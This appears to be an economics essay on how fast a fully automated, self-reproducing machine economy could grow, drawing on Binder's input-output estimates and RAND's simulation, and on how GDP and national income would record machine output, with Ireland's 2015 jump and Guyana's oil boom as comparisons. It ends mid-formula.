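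He did think accidents were possible. Two pricing programs once kept raising their prices in response to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a household, each may serve the next slightly badly, so the mine ends up doing something no household would have asked for.

But a company's history doesn't fix its future customers. A steelworks that began by supplying car makers will sell to a robot factory if the robot factory pays more. Alexander's post describes a battery company that first supplies family cars and later supplies the trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Nobody in this story plans a loop, since each firm only sells to whoever offers the best price.

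People might also pay for a loop deliberately, as an investment. A stake of $1 million that grew by 67% a year would be worth almost $13 million after five years. People already buy shares in companies that pay no dividends, because they expect to sell the shares or receive dividends later. However, a loop that could only ever make things like steel and mining robots, and could never trade them for something its owners wanted, would be a poor investment at any rate of growth. Human investors would therefore favour machine economies that could eventually serve consumption, even if the owners kept postponing the change. A government that wanted industrial capacity for military purposes might not care about consumption.

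Alexander's argument gives a good reason to expect that people will own the first loops, but a weaker reason to expect that no loops will form. It doesn't establish that people would remain the owners, and he was unsure whether ownership must always lead back to people.

### The passage from a consumer economy

Most of today's companies can't run without human customers, even if a machine economy could. On Korinek's figures for 2018, a 10% fall in US consumption would have cut spending by about $1.4 trillion a year, and investment would have had to rise by almost 40% to replace it. Even if it did, many companies would fail, because restaurants and clothing shops can't switch to making chips.

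*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why companies might cause such a fall even though they could all see it coming. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same job for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating. The dismissed worker replaces $30 of the lost income through another job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 of lost income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automated loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its nine competitors lose the other $31.50.

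Each firm therefore gains by automating, regardless of what the others do. In the model, each job is harder to automate than the last, so firms eventually stop. With these numbers and very many competitors, they automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits. Both workers and owners lose from the excess. A monopolist would automate only as many jobs as maximised its profits, because it would bear the whole $35 itself. Better AI makes the problem worse because it gives each firm another reason to automate, the hope of taking customers from the others. These gains cancel out when all the firms automate.

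The main version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some, the excess automation shrinks but doesn't always disappear. The model also covers only one industry, so it doesn't show whether mines, power stations and chip plants would expand fast enough to make up for the lost sales. The model is evidence that consumer industries could automate too much during the change, but it has no bearing on whether a machine economy could run afterwards.

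In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Lichtenberg reports that Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, a critic of Citrini's scenario, also argued that more nuance could support it, and that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky had written to him about Engels' pause. The pause weakens the missing-customer objection, because the economy grew for decades without rising wages to pay for its output. But British workers still had wages to spend, so the pause doesn't show what would happen in a machine economy where most people had none.

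Flight expects rising costs to slow the change. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Once AI cost more than a person for a given task, companies would keep the person. Higher computing prices would also make new data centres, power stations and chip plants more profitable, encouraging investment that could replace lost consumer spending. But a company can dismiss staff within weeks, while a chip plant takes years to build, so a slump could come first even if the machine economy later grew very fast.

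## How fast a self-reproducing machine economy could double

The steel-and-robot loop grew by 67% a year with invented recipes. For machines in general, growth depends on how productive they are and how much their owners reinvest. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, sum up a machine's productivity as "how many machines a machine can build per year". If owners reinvest a fixed share of output, then

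growth rate = share reinvested × machines built per machine − share worn out

Suppose that each year a machine can build one copy of itself and a tenth of all machines wear out. If owners reinvest 60% of output, the number of machines grows 50% a year. If they reinvest 20%, it grows 10%. If better technology lets each machine build more copies a year, growth speeds up from year to year.

The formula doesn't fit today's economy, because people still have to run the machines. A bakery with one baker, for example, gains little from a second oven. Rich countries have grown mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year. Once machines can do the baker's work too, the bakery can expand without hiring another person.

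Machines also need land and minerals, which they can't build. Trammell and Korinek doubt that these will stop growth in the foreseeable future, since natural resources earn less than 5% of income. If that share stays at 5%, doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^0.95, so output per machine falls by 3.4%, and after ten doublings it is 29% lower. Growth would slow gradually and eventually settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would sustain growth of 20%. In Korinek's example with people and machines sharing 100 units of land, growth ends much sooner because land earns 50% of income and technology doesn't improve.

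People's consumption could lag behind even if people owned every machine. Suppose robots can build robots by themselves, but consumer goods still take some human labour. In one case that Trammell and Korinek work through, machines account for a fixed share of consumer goods production. If that share is one third and the number of machines grows by 50% a year, consumption grows by only about 14%. If human labour is harder to replace than in this case, consumption growth stays tied to workers' productivity, which improves slowly. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it depends on a very particular formula, but it gives a technical reason, apart from trade and ownership, why two economies might grow at different speeds.

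### Binder's estimate for American industry

There was no published figure for how many machines a machine can build, so Binder, whose one-year doubling time opened this discussion, calculated one in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online posts. His May revision of the first part lowered the growth rates moderately.

Suppose a single industry uses 50 cents of supplies for each $1 of yearly output and needs 60 cents' worth of buildings and machines, which wear out at 8% a year. After paying for supplies and about 5 cents of replacements, the industry has 45 cents left for expansion. Each extra dollar of yearly output requires another 60 cents' worth of buildings and machines, so the industry can grow by 45/60, or 75%, a year.

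Binder solved the same problem for 398 US sectors at once. He used the BEA's 2017 tables for what each sector buys from the others, and other BEA records for each sector's capital stock and how fast it wears out. He added public roads, water systems and power plants, which raised total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Then he looked for the mix of sectors that would grow at the von Neumann rate, with nothing left over for consumption.

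His rates are continuously compounded, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate. At a rate of 0.70 a year, output doubles in about a year. The figures below are for plants that run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, except when they stop for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Rate per year | Growth over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 134% | 0.8 years |
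| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 101% | 1.0 years |
| Building delays | 0.59 | 80% | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 38% | 2.2 years |

Robots and computing reduce the growth rate only slightly because Binder expects them to be cheap compared with wages. He assumes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces about four full-time employees. Replacing any worker, in a factory or an office, also requires computing, and a $425,000 installation supplies enough to replace 130 of them. That figure rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. In his August article, Binder wrote that even a tenfold rise in these costs would not change growth significantly. The May figures show a larger effect, with the growth rate falling from 0.79 to 0.46 and the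 doubling time rising to a year and a half.

The mining step doubles the capital that mines and wells need for each unit of output. Copper ore averaged about 2% metal in 1900 and averages 0.5% today, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for the same metal. But poorer metal ores lower the rate by only about 0.02. Oil matters much more, because people have already extracted roughly half of what is recoverable, and building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the rest.

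This step may leave the rate too high if the machine economy has to give up fossil fuels. Before delays and consumption, Binder calculates a rate of 0.45 for a grid of solar panels and four-hour batteries at the costs projected for 2030, and 0.50 for a nuclear grid. If delays and consumption reduced these rates in the same proportion as in the table, output would double in three to three and a half years.

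Construction delays slow doubling because materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing. If a factory takes a year to build, its materials wait about six months on average, since some arrive at the start and some just before it opens. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

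For the last step, he uses a standard model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. In the model, they put a little over half of the possible growth into expansion. Competition might push them to reinvest more. If two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.80, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output after two years.

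### How far to trust the estimate

The method has a good record in ordinary conditions. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed it, used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The result isn't peculiar to the United States. With free labour and today's plant hours, Binder gets 0.61 for the United States from the detailed tables. Coarser data for 16 rich countries, excluding Ireland and Britain because of problems with their statistics, give an average of 0.54.

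But no economy has ever run these recipes at anything like this speed or without workers. The tables also wouldn't show a shortage of one specialised machine tool, or of the know-how to run a chip plant, because each sector is an average over many products. Binder also says that he wrote the technical appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text. Forethought's researchers tentatively reached a similar figure by other means. They put the doubling time of self-replicating robots at around a year, whereas the world's robots most recently took six years to double.

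Binder himself thinks the estimate is too low, because companies chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes the offices, driver's cabs and payroll services that exist only for employees, and lets each industry choose cheaper, less durable equipment. He also lets some industries return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage once labour costs almost nothing. With these changes, the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months if nothing is consumed.

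Delays limit these gains. Suppose machines could expand at a rate of 0.8 a year if new equipment worked immediately. With a half-year delay, the actual rate is about 0.59. If the machines' productivity then doubles, the rate rises only to about 0.98, because the faster an economy grows, the more output it forgoes while waiting for new equipment to start working. Past a certain growth rate, building equipment faster would help a machine economy more than making the equipment more productive.

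### The change from today's industries

All these rates describe an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and the US mix is very different. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would make up 17% of the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from 5% to almost 20%. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%, so even an enormous investment in them would leave most of the shift undone.

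Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast industries would grow if AI could do all the work from the first day and people's consumption never fell below today's level. Machinery and metals would double within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities would be slowest, since they are already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as his measure of the whole economy. If half of output went into investment and new capital took half a year to come into use, utilities would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3.

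Existing buildings and equipment would speed growth only a little. The country has about $50 trillion worth, but much of that is housing, shops and hospitals, which people still use and can't easily be turned into factories. Recycling whatever people could spare would save a few months at most. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't help either, because the industries that make machines could not expand any faster.

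### Why RAND's simulation grows so much more slowly

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2025) compared two imaginary futures. In "Tool World", AI only helps people with their work and research. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people in both. Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, GDP grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was lower, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth pulled up the average.

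At 5.8% a year, output doubles in about 12 years, compared with about two years in Binder's estimate. Sytsma assumes that agents can fully replace human workers, that they are safe, and that the transition goes smoothly, so the gap does not come from doubts about whether AI can do the work.

Much of the gap comes from saving. Sytsma's economy invests 20% to 30% of its output, close to what rich countries invest now. Machines that copy themselves once a year and wear out at 5% a year would increase by 95% a year if owners reinvested everything, but by only 20% if they reinvested a quarter. Binder's own model shows a similar slowdown. With investment at 30% of output and no building delays, the second doubling of utilities takes 2.8 years, or about 28% growth a year.

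That is still far above 5.8%, and the supply of agents explains much of the remaining gap. Binder assumes full automation from the start, whereas Sytsma's economy has to build up its agents by buying computing hardware. Depending on the run, it spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware, and the number of agents a given amount of hardware can support varies by a factor of 1,000. These two settings had the most effect on how far Agent World pulled ahead. Ordinary capital also slows growth, because it always has a 35% weight in production. When agents do nearly all the work, doubling their number without adding buildings and other equipment raises output by only 57%.

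The 5.8% is also an average over 20 years, including early years in which agents are scarce. In the runs where agents eventually make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. Growth in those runs approaches Binder's slower estimates, but only after two decades. So the two models disagree less about how fast an automated economy could grow than about how much people would invest and how quickly agents would become plentiful. (They also measure different things, since Binder tracks physical output and Sytsma tracks GDP.)

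### The dispute over full automation

Binder's calculation begins once machines can do all the work. He acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but argues that they are then in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a forecast about technology.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will limit how fast this happens. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

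Binder answers several versions of this objection. He thinks slow adoption would cause a delay of a few years at most, much less than the uncertainty about when the necessary AI will arrive. He argues that regulation in one place would push the robot factories elsewhere, and the places that accepted them would soon be much richer. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

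Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings, or about nine years at Binder's rate of 0.32. But the argument works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task is maintaining chip plants, former cashiers and accountants may need years of training, and the shortage would begin much earlier.

His answer on regulation is a good reason to think some government would eventually allow such an economy, but it leaves open how soon. A machine economy could avoid some of the obstacles Kapoor and colleagues have in mind, such as clinical trials, which robots making steel for other robots wouldn't need. It would still need permission for mines, power lines and factories. Long waits for buildings would slow its growth, but not to anywhere near 2%. In Binder's model, an average wait of two years lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49, before accounting for consumption and costlier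 energy. The institutional objection is therefore more convincing about when rapid growth would start, and whether automation would ever be complete, than about how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

### Buying the first machines from people

A new machine sector would have hardly any output to reinvest, so it would have to buy its first factories, land and electricity from people. In Part 2's simple model of this stage, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a fully automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% of GDP, about what the United States now invests in buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. The delay is only about seven years because the sector doubles roughly once a year, and seven doublings make up for an investment 130 times smaller.

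We can also use this model to estimate how quickly the openness ratio might fall. Suppose the sector could grow at 0.6 a year without outside help, sells nothing to people, and buys the same amount from them every year. If we measure its value added after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines, its openness ratio after t years is 1 / (e^(0.6t) − 1).

| Years after the start | Openness ratio |
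|---|---|
| 1 | 122% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.8% |

The ratios are the same whether the investors put in 13% of GDP or 0.1%, because a larger investment raises purchases and output by the same proportion. The ratios would fall more slowly if the sector kept needing something that only people could supply, or if it bought more from people as it grew.

Exchange with people could be even heavier than this in the first years. Forethought thinks that the first stage, with AI systems directing human workers, could by itself multiply physical output by ten within a few years. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first and factories may hire more people. The new sector would have little to sell, so investors would have to pay for most of this, normally in return for shares or debt. People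 would therefore begin with large claims on the machines.

Even if the sector later built its own machines and power stations, it would have to acquire more land for mines, factories and solar panels with each doubling. Unless machine firms had bought that land outright, they would keep paying rent to its owners long after they had stopped buying goods from people. The openness ratio leaves out this rent.

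## Which machine activity GDP would count

National accounts would treat a copper mine without workers like any other mine, because statisticians record output the same way whether a person or a machine did the work. They classify it by which company or household produced it, which country that producer belongs to and what the buyer did with it. Depending on these facts, machine output could add to a country's GDP, cancel out in the calculation, appear in another country's figures or not be counted at all.

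The rules for what GDP counts come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard that the United Nations last revised in 2025. The revision keeps the basic framework of the 2008 version. Countries have until about 2029 or 2030 to adopt the revision, according to an IMF release republished by EACCNY, a business chamber in New York.

### Inputs, equipment and trained models

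The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the new standard, classifies artificial intelligence as a type of software. A trained model therefore counts as an investment if its owner uses it in production for more than a year. Other machine output falls under older rules.

| What a machine firm makes | How statisticians treat it |
|---|---|
| Steel, electricity or AI services that another firm uses up | Intermediate good, cancels out |
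| Spare parts for ordinary repairs | Intermediate good, cancels out |
| Robots, power stations and software used for more than a year | Investment |
| Unsold steel, half-built factories | Investment, as an increase in stocks |
| Anything a resident household buys, except a new home | Consumption |
| Anything a foreign buyer takes | Export |

Statisticians can classify the same AI service in several ways. A law firm that pays a monthly fee for a model is buying an intermediate good, while a student who pays the same fee is consuming. A company that buys a three-year licence and takes on the risks and rewards of owning the copy is investing. If the developer gives copies away, statisticians record no transaction. A cooking robot counts as investment if a restaurant buys it and as consumption if a family buys it for their home, and only the restaurant's meals add to GDP.

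The one-year rule could matter a lot if machines became obsolete quickly. Suppose a factory spends $12 a year on tools. If the tools last thirteen months, they count as investment, but if they last eleven months, they count as inputs and GDP is $12 lower. AI developers already replace their leading models within months. Statisticians could treat each new model as an extension of the last, which the draft also counts as investment, but they would have to decide that the two were the same piece of software.

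The new standard also counts data as an asset. If robots recorded their own work and firms used the records for years to train other robots, the cost of collecting the records would count as investment. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA article, estimates that counting the data US firms produce for themselves would have raised average annual growth by only 0.07 percentage points between 2002 and 2024.

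Machine output is easier to include in GDP than to identify within it. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that BEA tracks thousands of products, including three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking, but has no category for AI alone. It counts AI chips with other chips, and AI models with other software, computer services and research. To separate them, BEA could build a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures for an activity that cuts across industries. It has done this for the digital economy, which made up 10% of US GDP in 2022.

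An AI account would first need to define AI production, and it isn't obvious whether building a data centre should count. It would also need sales figures from private data firms or from the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia. Highfill and colleagues say that changing the government's own surveys would take many years, and an economy that doubled every year would grow more than thirtyfold in five. Strassner's IMF paper, *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, gives AI its own line within software. That line would eventually show how much a country invests in trained models, but not how much it invests in the robots and mines that the models run.

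### Why a robot's electricity is not like a worker's lunch

The accounts recognise three basic activities: production, consumption to satisfy human wants or needs, and accumulation of capital. Companies can produce and accumulate, but under another draft chapter, the United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, companies other than central banks don't consume. The accounts therefore count what people need to stay alive as final output, and most of what machines need to keep running as an input to production.

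Suppose a mine sells $40 of metal to a workshop, which turns it into a machine worth $100. The workshop pays its one worker $50 and keeps $10. The worker spends the $50 on food from a farm. If the mine and the farm buy nothing from anyone else, GDP is $150: $100 for the machine and $50 for the food. Then a robot that runs on $50 of electricity replaces the worker, and solar panels replace the farm's crops. The workshop still makes the same machine, but GDP falls to $100.

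The drop makes sense if GDP is supposed to show what is available for people to use or invest. But GDP could be an extremely misleading guide to the size of a machine economy. In Korinek's example with 100 units of land, either 100 people produce 100 units and eat them all, or 600 machines produce 600 units and use them all for upkeep. The people's GDP is 100. If the machines' upkeep consists of electricity and repairs, their GDP is zero, even though they produce six times as much as the people. If it consists of replacing worn-out machines that lasted several years, their GDP is 600, but it falls to zero after subtracting depreciation, the value that equipment loses through wear and obsolescence.

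A growing loop does add to GDP. The steel and robot companies described earlier started with 360 tonnes of steel and 180 robots, used them all up and finished with 600 tonnes and 300 robots. A robot was worth 2.5 tonnes of steel, so they produced the equivalent of 1,350 tonnes and used up 810. Their GDP was the difference, 540 tonnes, which equals the increase in their stocks. So a machine economy that sold nothing to people would add to GDP only by growing or by replacing long-lived equipment.

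### From sales of 100 to consumption of 2.5

Suppose a group of fully automated firms starts up in a country and nothing else there changes. In their first year, the firms sell 100 in total, of which 60 is steel, power and other inputs that they sell to one another and use up. Another 30 is new equipment that they also sell to one another, and 12 of this replaces worn-out equipment. They sell the last 10 to people, who pay with dividends from the firms. Residents own a quarter of the shares and foreign direct investors own the rest. A direct investor has a lasting stake in a company, normally at least 10% of the votes.

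| Measure | Calculation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 − 60 | 40 |
| GDP net of depreciation | 40 − 12 | 28 |
| National income (GNI) | 40 − 21 | 19 |
| Net national income | 19 − 12 | 7 |
| Residents' consumption | 10 × ¼ | 2.5 |

The firms pay no wages, so all 28 left after depreciation is profit. Three-quarters of it, or 21, belongs to the foreign investors. They receive 7.5 as dividends and the firms reinvest the other 13.5. Statisticians treat a direct investor's share of reinvested profit as if the investor had received it and put it back, so GNI excludes the whole 21. Residents earn the other 7, of which they spend 2.5 and the firms reinvest 4.5. The foreigners spend their dividends on the firms' goods, which count as exports. Adding up purchases instead of production gives the same GDP, with 2.5 of consumption, 30 of investment and 7.5 of exports.

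None of these figures is wrong. The 40 is real production, and a country deciding how much electricity it needed would want to know about it. But anybody who took 40 as the gain to residents would overstate it more than fivefold. (Taxes on the firms, which the example leaves out, would keep more of the income in the country.)

GNI can also mislead. If foreigners owned all the shares, residents would earn nothing, yet GNI would still rise by 12, because it includes depreciation and statisticians subtract only the foreign owners' profit after depreciation. If the shares belonged instead to millions of small foreign investors, statisticians would subtract only the 7.5 of dividends. GNI would then rise by 32.5 and net national income by 20.5, although residents would still own none of the shares.

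Over several years, a machine economy inside a country would look like an investment boom, with consumption a shrinking share of GDP. Suppose the country's GDP was 100 before the machine firms arrived, with 68 of consumption and 18 of investment, close to the US shares Korinek reported for 2018. If the machine firms then double three times and the rest of the economy does not grow, the shares change as follows.

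| | GDP | Consumption | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the firms arrive | 100 | 68% | 18% |
| First year | 140 | 50% | 34% |
| After three doublings | 420 | 21% | 61% |

Consumption rises by almost a third, from 68 to 88, while its share of GDP falls by more than two-thirds. Citrini's "Ghost GDP" would appear in these accounts as ordinary investment and profit. Countries that industrialise quickly also invest a large share of their output, so this pattern alone wouldn't prove that a machine economy had arrived. Statisticians would also want to see wages falling as a share of income and equipment going mainly to firms that make more equipment.

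The boom adds to GDP only in the country that makes the equipment. If the firms had imported their 30 of equipment, they would have sold 70 in total and used up 60 of it, so GDP would have risen by only 10. Investment would still have risen by 30, but an equal rise in imports would have cancelled it out. A country that imports its robots could therefore install many of them before its GDP rose much.

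### Machines abroad

A company that runs a mine or factory in another country for a year or more has, in effect, a separate business there, even if it never registers a local subsidiary. That business's output counts toward the GDP of the country where it operates. If all the firms in the example were in another country and residents held their quarter as direct investors, that country would record the investment boom, and GDP in the residents' own country would not rise. Their country's GNI and net national income would still both rise by 7, and residents could buy the same 2.5 of goods as imports.

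In principle, national accounts would still cover robots working on the high seas, because every enterprise has to be resident somewhere. Ships count toward the country from which their operator runs them, whatever flag they fly, and statisticians could apply the same rule to floating factories. A company with no physical presence belongs to the country where it is registered.

Trained models are harder to assign to a country than mines are, because a company can transfer ownership of a model without moving any equipment. Statisticians assign such an asset to its economic owner, whoever takes the risks and receives the benefits of using it, which may not be the legal owner. Within a multinational group, it can be hard to tell which subsidiary is the economic owner, and the new standard recommends a decision tree for identifying it. World GDP should be the same whichever country the model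 is assigned to.

### Equipment that never has a price

Output can also disappear from world GDP if firms build their own equipment. The rule is to value that equipment at the market price of similar equipment, or at the cost of making it if there is no reliable price. If the steel and robot companies merged with all the other firms in a closed loop, sales between them would become transfers inside one company, and there might be no market price left to use.

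Suppose this company owns $100 of machines. In a year, they build $60 of new ones without any purchases from outside, and $12 of the old ones wear out. At market prices, the company would add $60 to GDP. If statisticians valued the new machines at cost instead, they would count only the $12 of wear and an allowance for a normal return on capital, since there are no wages or supplies to include. With an allowance of 8%, or $8, the company would add only $20. The error is large because the machines earn far more than a normal return, as they would in a fast-growing loop. It would be much smaller if even a few firms sold similar machines openly, since statisticians could then use those prices.

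GDP could undercount software that AI writes for a firm's own use. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates the value of software and data that firms make for themselves from the wages of the workers who make them, adding other costs in proportion. If AI wrote the programs, those wages would fall and the estimate might too, even if firms were producing more software. BEA could correct for this by counting computing costs directly, but the estimate would still miss most of the value of an AI system that was cheap to make and very profitable to use.

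### Agents without an owner

Under the System of National Accounts (SNA), a producer or buyer must be able to own assets, take on debts and be held legally responsible for its decisions. The United Nations draft also assumes that every asset has both a legal and an economic owner. An AI agent that ran on rented computers, held its own digital currency and was accountable to nobody would fit neither rule.

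Suppose such an agent rents $40 of computing from a data centre and charges a drug company $100 to check the quality of a batch of medicine, which patients then buy for $150. If none of the three buys any other inputs, the data centre adds $40 of value, the drug company adds $50 and the agent adds $60, but statisticians have no producer to assign the agent's $60 to. Adding up the value from recorded producers gives a GDP of $90, while adding up final purchases gives $150. Statisticians would notice the gap and might trace part of it to agents. But if ownerless agents traded only with one another and built their own equipment, neither total would include their output.

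Statisticians could solve this by inventing an owner. They already do so when a foreigner owns land, creating an artificial resident company to hold it so that all land has an owner in the country. They could do the same for agents on local servers, if they could find the agents. They might also stretch the existing definition, since it covers entities that either society or the law recognises.

Legal personhood would bring the agents into GDP, but national income would then no longer show whether people were gaining. Suppose the automated firms in the example owned themselves, paid no dividends and made extra equipment in place of the 10 of output that people had bought. As resident companies, they would raise GDP and GNI by 40 and net national income by 28, but no person would receive anything. National income combines the income of resident companies, governments and households, so people's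 gains would be visible only in the separate figures for household income and consumption.

### Ireland and the patents that moved

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that the economy had grown by 26.3% in 2015. The jump followed moves by a few multinational companies to bring some very large businesses into the country, at least on paper. Connolly (2017), in *Global Production and Economic Globalization*, writes that Ireland's stock of capital rose by €300 billion in 2015, mostly in intellectual property. According to Khder et al., neither employment nor new physical capital rose to match.

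Patents can have this effect. Suppose an Irish company pays a factory abroad €40 to make goods from its parent group's designs, and sells the goods for €100. If it also pays a foreign affiliate €55 for the right to use the designs, it adds €5 to Irish GDP. Once the Irish company owns the designs, the €55 payment stops and the company adds €60, even though the factory, its workers and the customers haven't moved. Ireland's trade surplus rose from €35 billion to €70 billion in 2015, partly for this reason.

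OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) defends the figure. Decision-making and control over the patents seemed to have moved to Ireland along with the legal title, so the Irish companies were their economic owners. GDP would have risen by the same amount if an independent Irish company had bought the same patents. The OECD adds that statisticians can't simply remove the effect of these moves, because they would have to invent prices for trade inside companies all over the world. It still sees the episode as a warning against using GDP to measure people's material well-being.

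The increase can be divided up using Connolly's figures, as in the example of the machine firms. These figures are in current prices, so the rise in GDP is 32.4% instead of 26.3%.

| | Example | Ireland, 2014 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in GDP | 40 | €62.7 billion |
| Extra depreciation | 12 (30%) | €30.7 billion (49%) |
| Extra income to foreign owners | 21 (52.5%) | €23.5 billion (37%) |
| Rise in net national income | 7 (17.5%) | €8.3 billion (13%) |

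Ireland's gross national income (GNI) rose by 24.1%, while its net national income rose by 6.4%. The gap arose because GNI includes depreciation, which had doubled. Foreigners owned most of the new patents, but depreciation on those patents still counted towards Irish GNI.

A review group chaired by the central bank's governor, Philip Lane, therefore proposed a new measure, modified GNI or GNI\*. It subtracts depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft. It also removes the income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland while their shareholders remained elsewhere. This adjustment addresses the problem of small foreign investors from the example. In 2025, the adjustments lowered national income from €430 billion to €334 billion, or 55.4% of GDP, according to the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*.

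The measures still give very different growth rates for the same year. In 2025, real GDP grew by 8.0%, ordinary GNI by 0.9% and GNI* by 4.7%. Consumer spending grew by 2.6%, the CSO reports. Investment rose by 31.5%, mostly because companies recorded more research and development, but imports of research largely offset this in GDP. In the second quarter of 2026, GDP rose by 10.2%, while spending by Irish households, government and domestic business fell by 0.8%, according to the CSO's *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 2 2026*.

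Ireland is good evidence that GDP can grow very fast without a comparable gain for residents, and that official statisticians can detect this within a year or two if they publish the right measures. But it is poor evidence about a machine economy, because the patents existed before 2015 and were already earning money elsewhere, so moving them to Ireland added little or nothing to world output. A machine economy would produce new things, and its use of land, electricity and construction would be visible. The Irish companies also sold mostly to outside customers, whereas machine firms would sell mainly to one another.

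A machine economy could, however, share a problem Ireland had with publishing its data. Ireland's Central Statistics Office promises confidentiality to the companies that supply its data, and so few companies caused the 2015 jump in GDP that the office had to withhold many details. If a handful of firms owned most of a country's robots and trained models, its statisticians might know a great deal about the machine economy but be unable to publish it.

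### Guyana and the oil that people did produce

Guyana's growth came from new oil production, which began offshore in late 2019. Its real GDP rose by 62.3% in 2022, according to the Caribbean Development Bank's *Country Economic Review 2022*. At that rate, an economy doubles in about 17 months. The IMF (2025) put average growth since 2022 at 47% a year, higher than the 38% Binder calculates for an automated economy that consumes some of its output.

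The ordinary accounts recorded all this without new rules. They also showed that oil and the rest of the economy were growing at different speeds, because they report the two separately. In 2022 the non-oil economy grew by 11.5%. In 2024 oil output rose by nearly 58% and the rest by over 13%. No country yet publishes a similar split for machines, although Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP is an attempt at one for the United States.

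The slower part of Guyana's economy also grew. The end of pandemic restrictions helped in 2022, and the government has been building roads and other infrastructure on a large scale. Oil money reaches the public budget through taxes, royalties and a national fund, so people can gain from a fast-growing sector even when it employs few of them. The growth rates alone don't show how much residents gained, though. Foreign companies produce the oil and take a share of the profits, so GNI would be a better guide than GDP, as in Ireland.

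Guyana's oil boom differs from a machine economy in how the output is used. Guyana exports its oil, mostly to be burned in vehicles and power stations that serve people. Clark's *IMF praises Guyana’s rapid economic transformation* reports a current account surplus of 24.5% of GDP in 2024. A machine economy that reinvested its output would show large investment instead of large exports. Oil wells also don't build other oil wells. Growth comes in steps as companies bring ready-made production vessels into service, and then it slows. According to the Guyana High Commission in South Africa's *IMF commends Guyana’s massive economic transformation*, the IMF projected 2025 growth of only about 10¼% for the whole economy and 13% outside oil, which implies slower growth in the oil sector than in the rest. Guyana also has fewer than a million people, so a single oilfield can double its GDP, which no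 single project could do in the United States.

Every barrel of oil that Guyana sells leaves less in the ground, but GDP makes no deduction for this. Under the 2025 SNA, statisticians will subtract such depletion from net measures of income, as they already do with wear on equipment. They would need to do the same for robot mines. If 5 of the machine firms' 40 came from running down a copper deposit, the increase in GDP net of depreciation and depletion would be 23 instead of 28, and it would keep shrinking as the firms moved on to poorer ore and used up more of it.

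## Measuring real growth on each side of the split

Guyana publishes separate growth rates for oil and for everything else, dividing its economy by what producers make. For a machine economy, who is buying also matters, because real growth depends on how buyers divide their spending.

To calculate real growth, statisticians take the growth rate of each good's quantity and average these rates, giving more weight to the goods that buyers spend more on. Philip Trammell, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, gives the formula in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026):

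real growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Suppose that the output of machine goods, such as robots and chips, doubles in a year, while the output of human goods, such as meals and haircuts, grows by 2%. Machine goods make up 5% of what people buy and 95% of what machine firms buy, leaving out anything they use up within the year. Growth is then:

- for people's purchases, 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.9%
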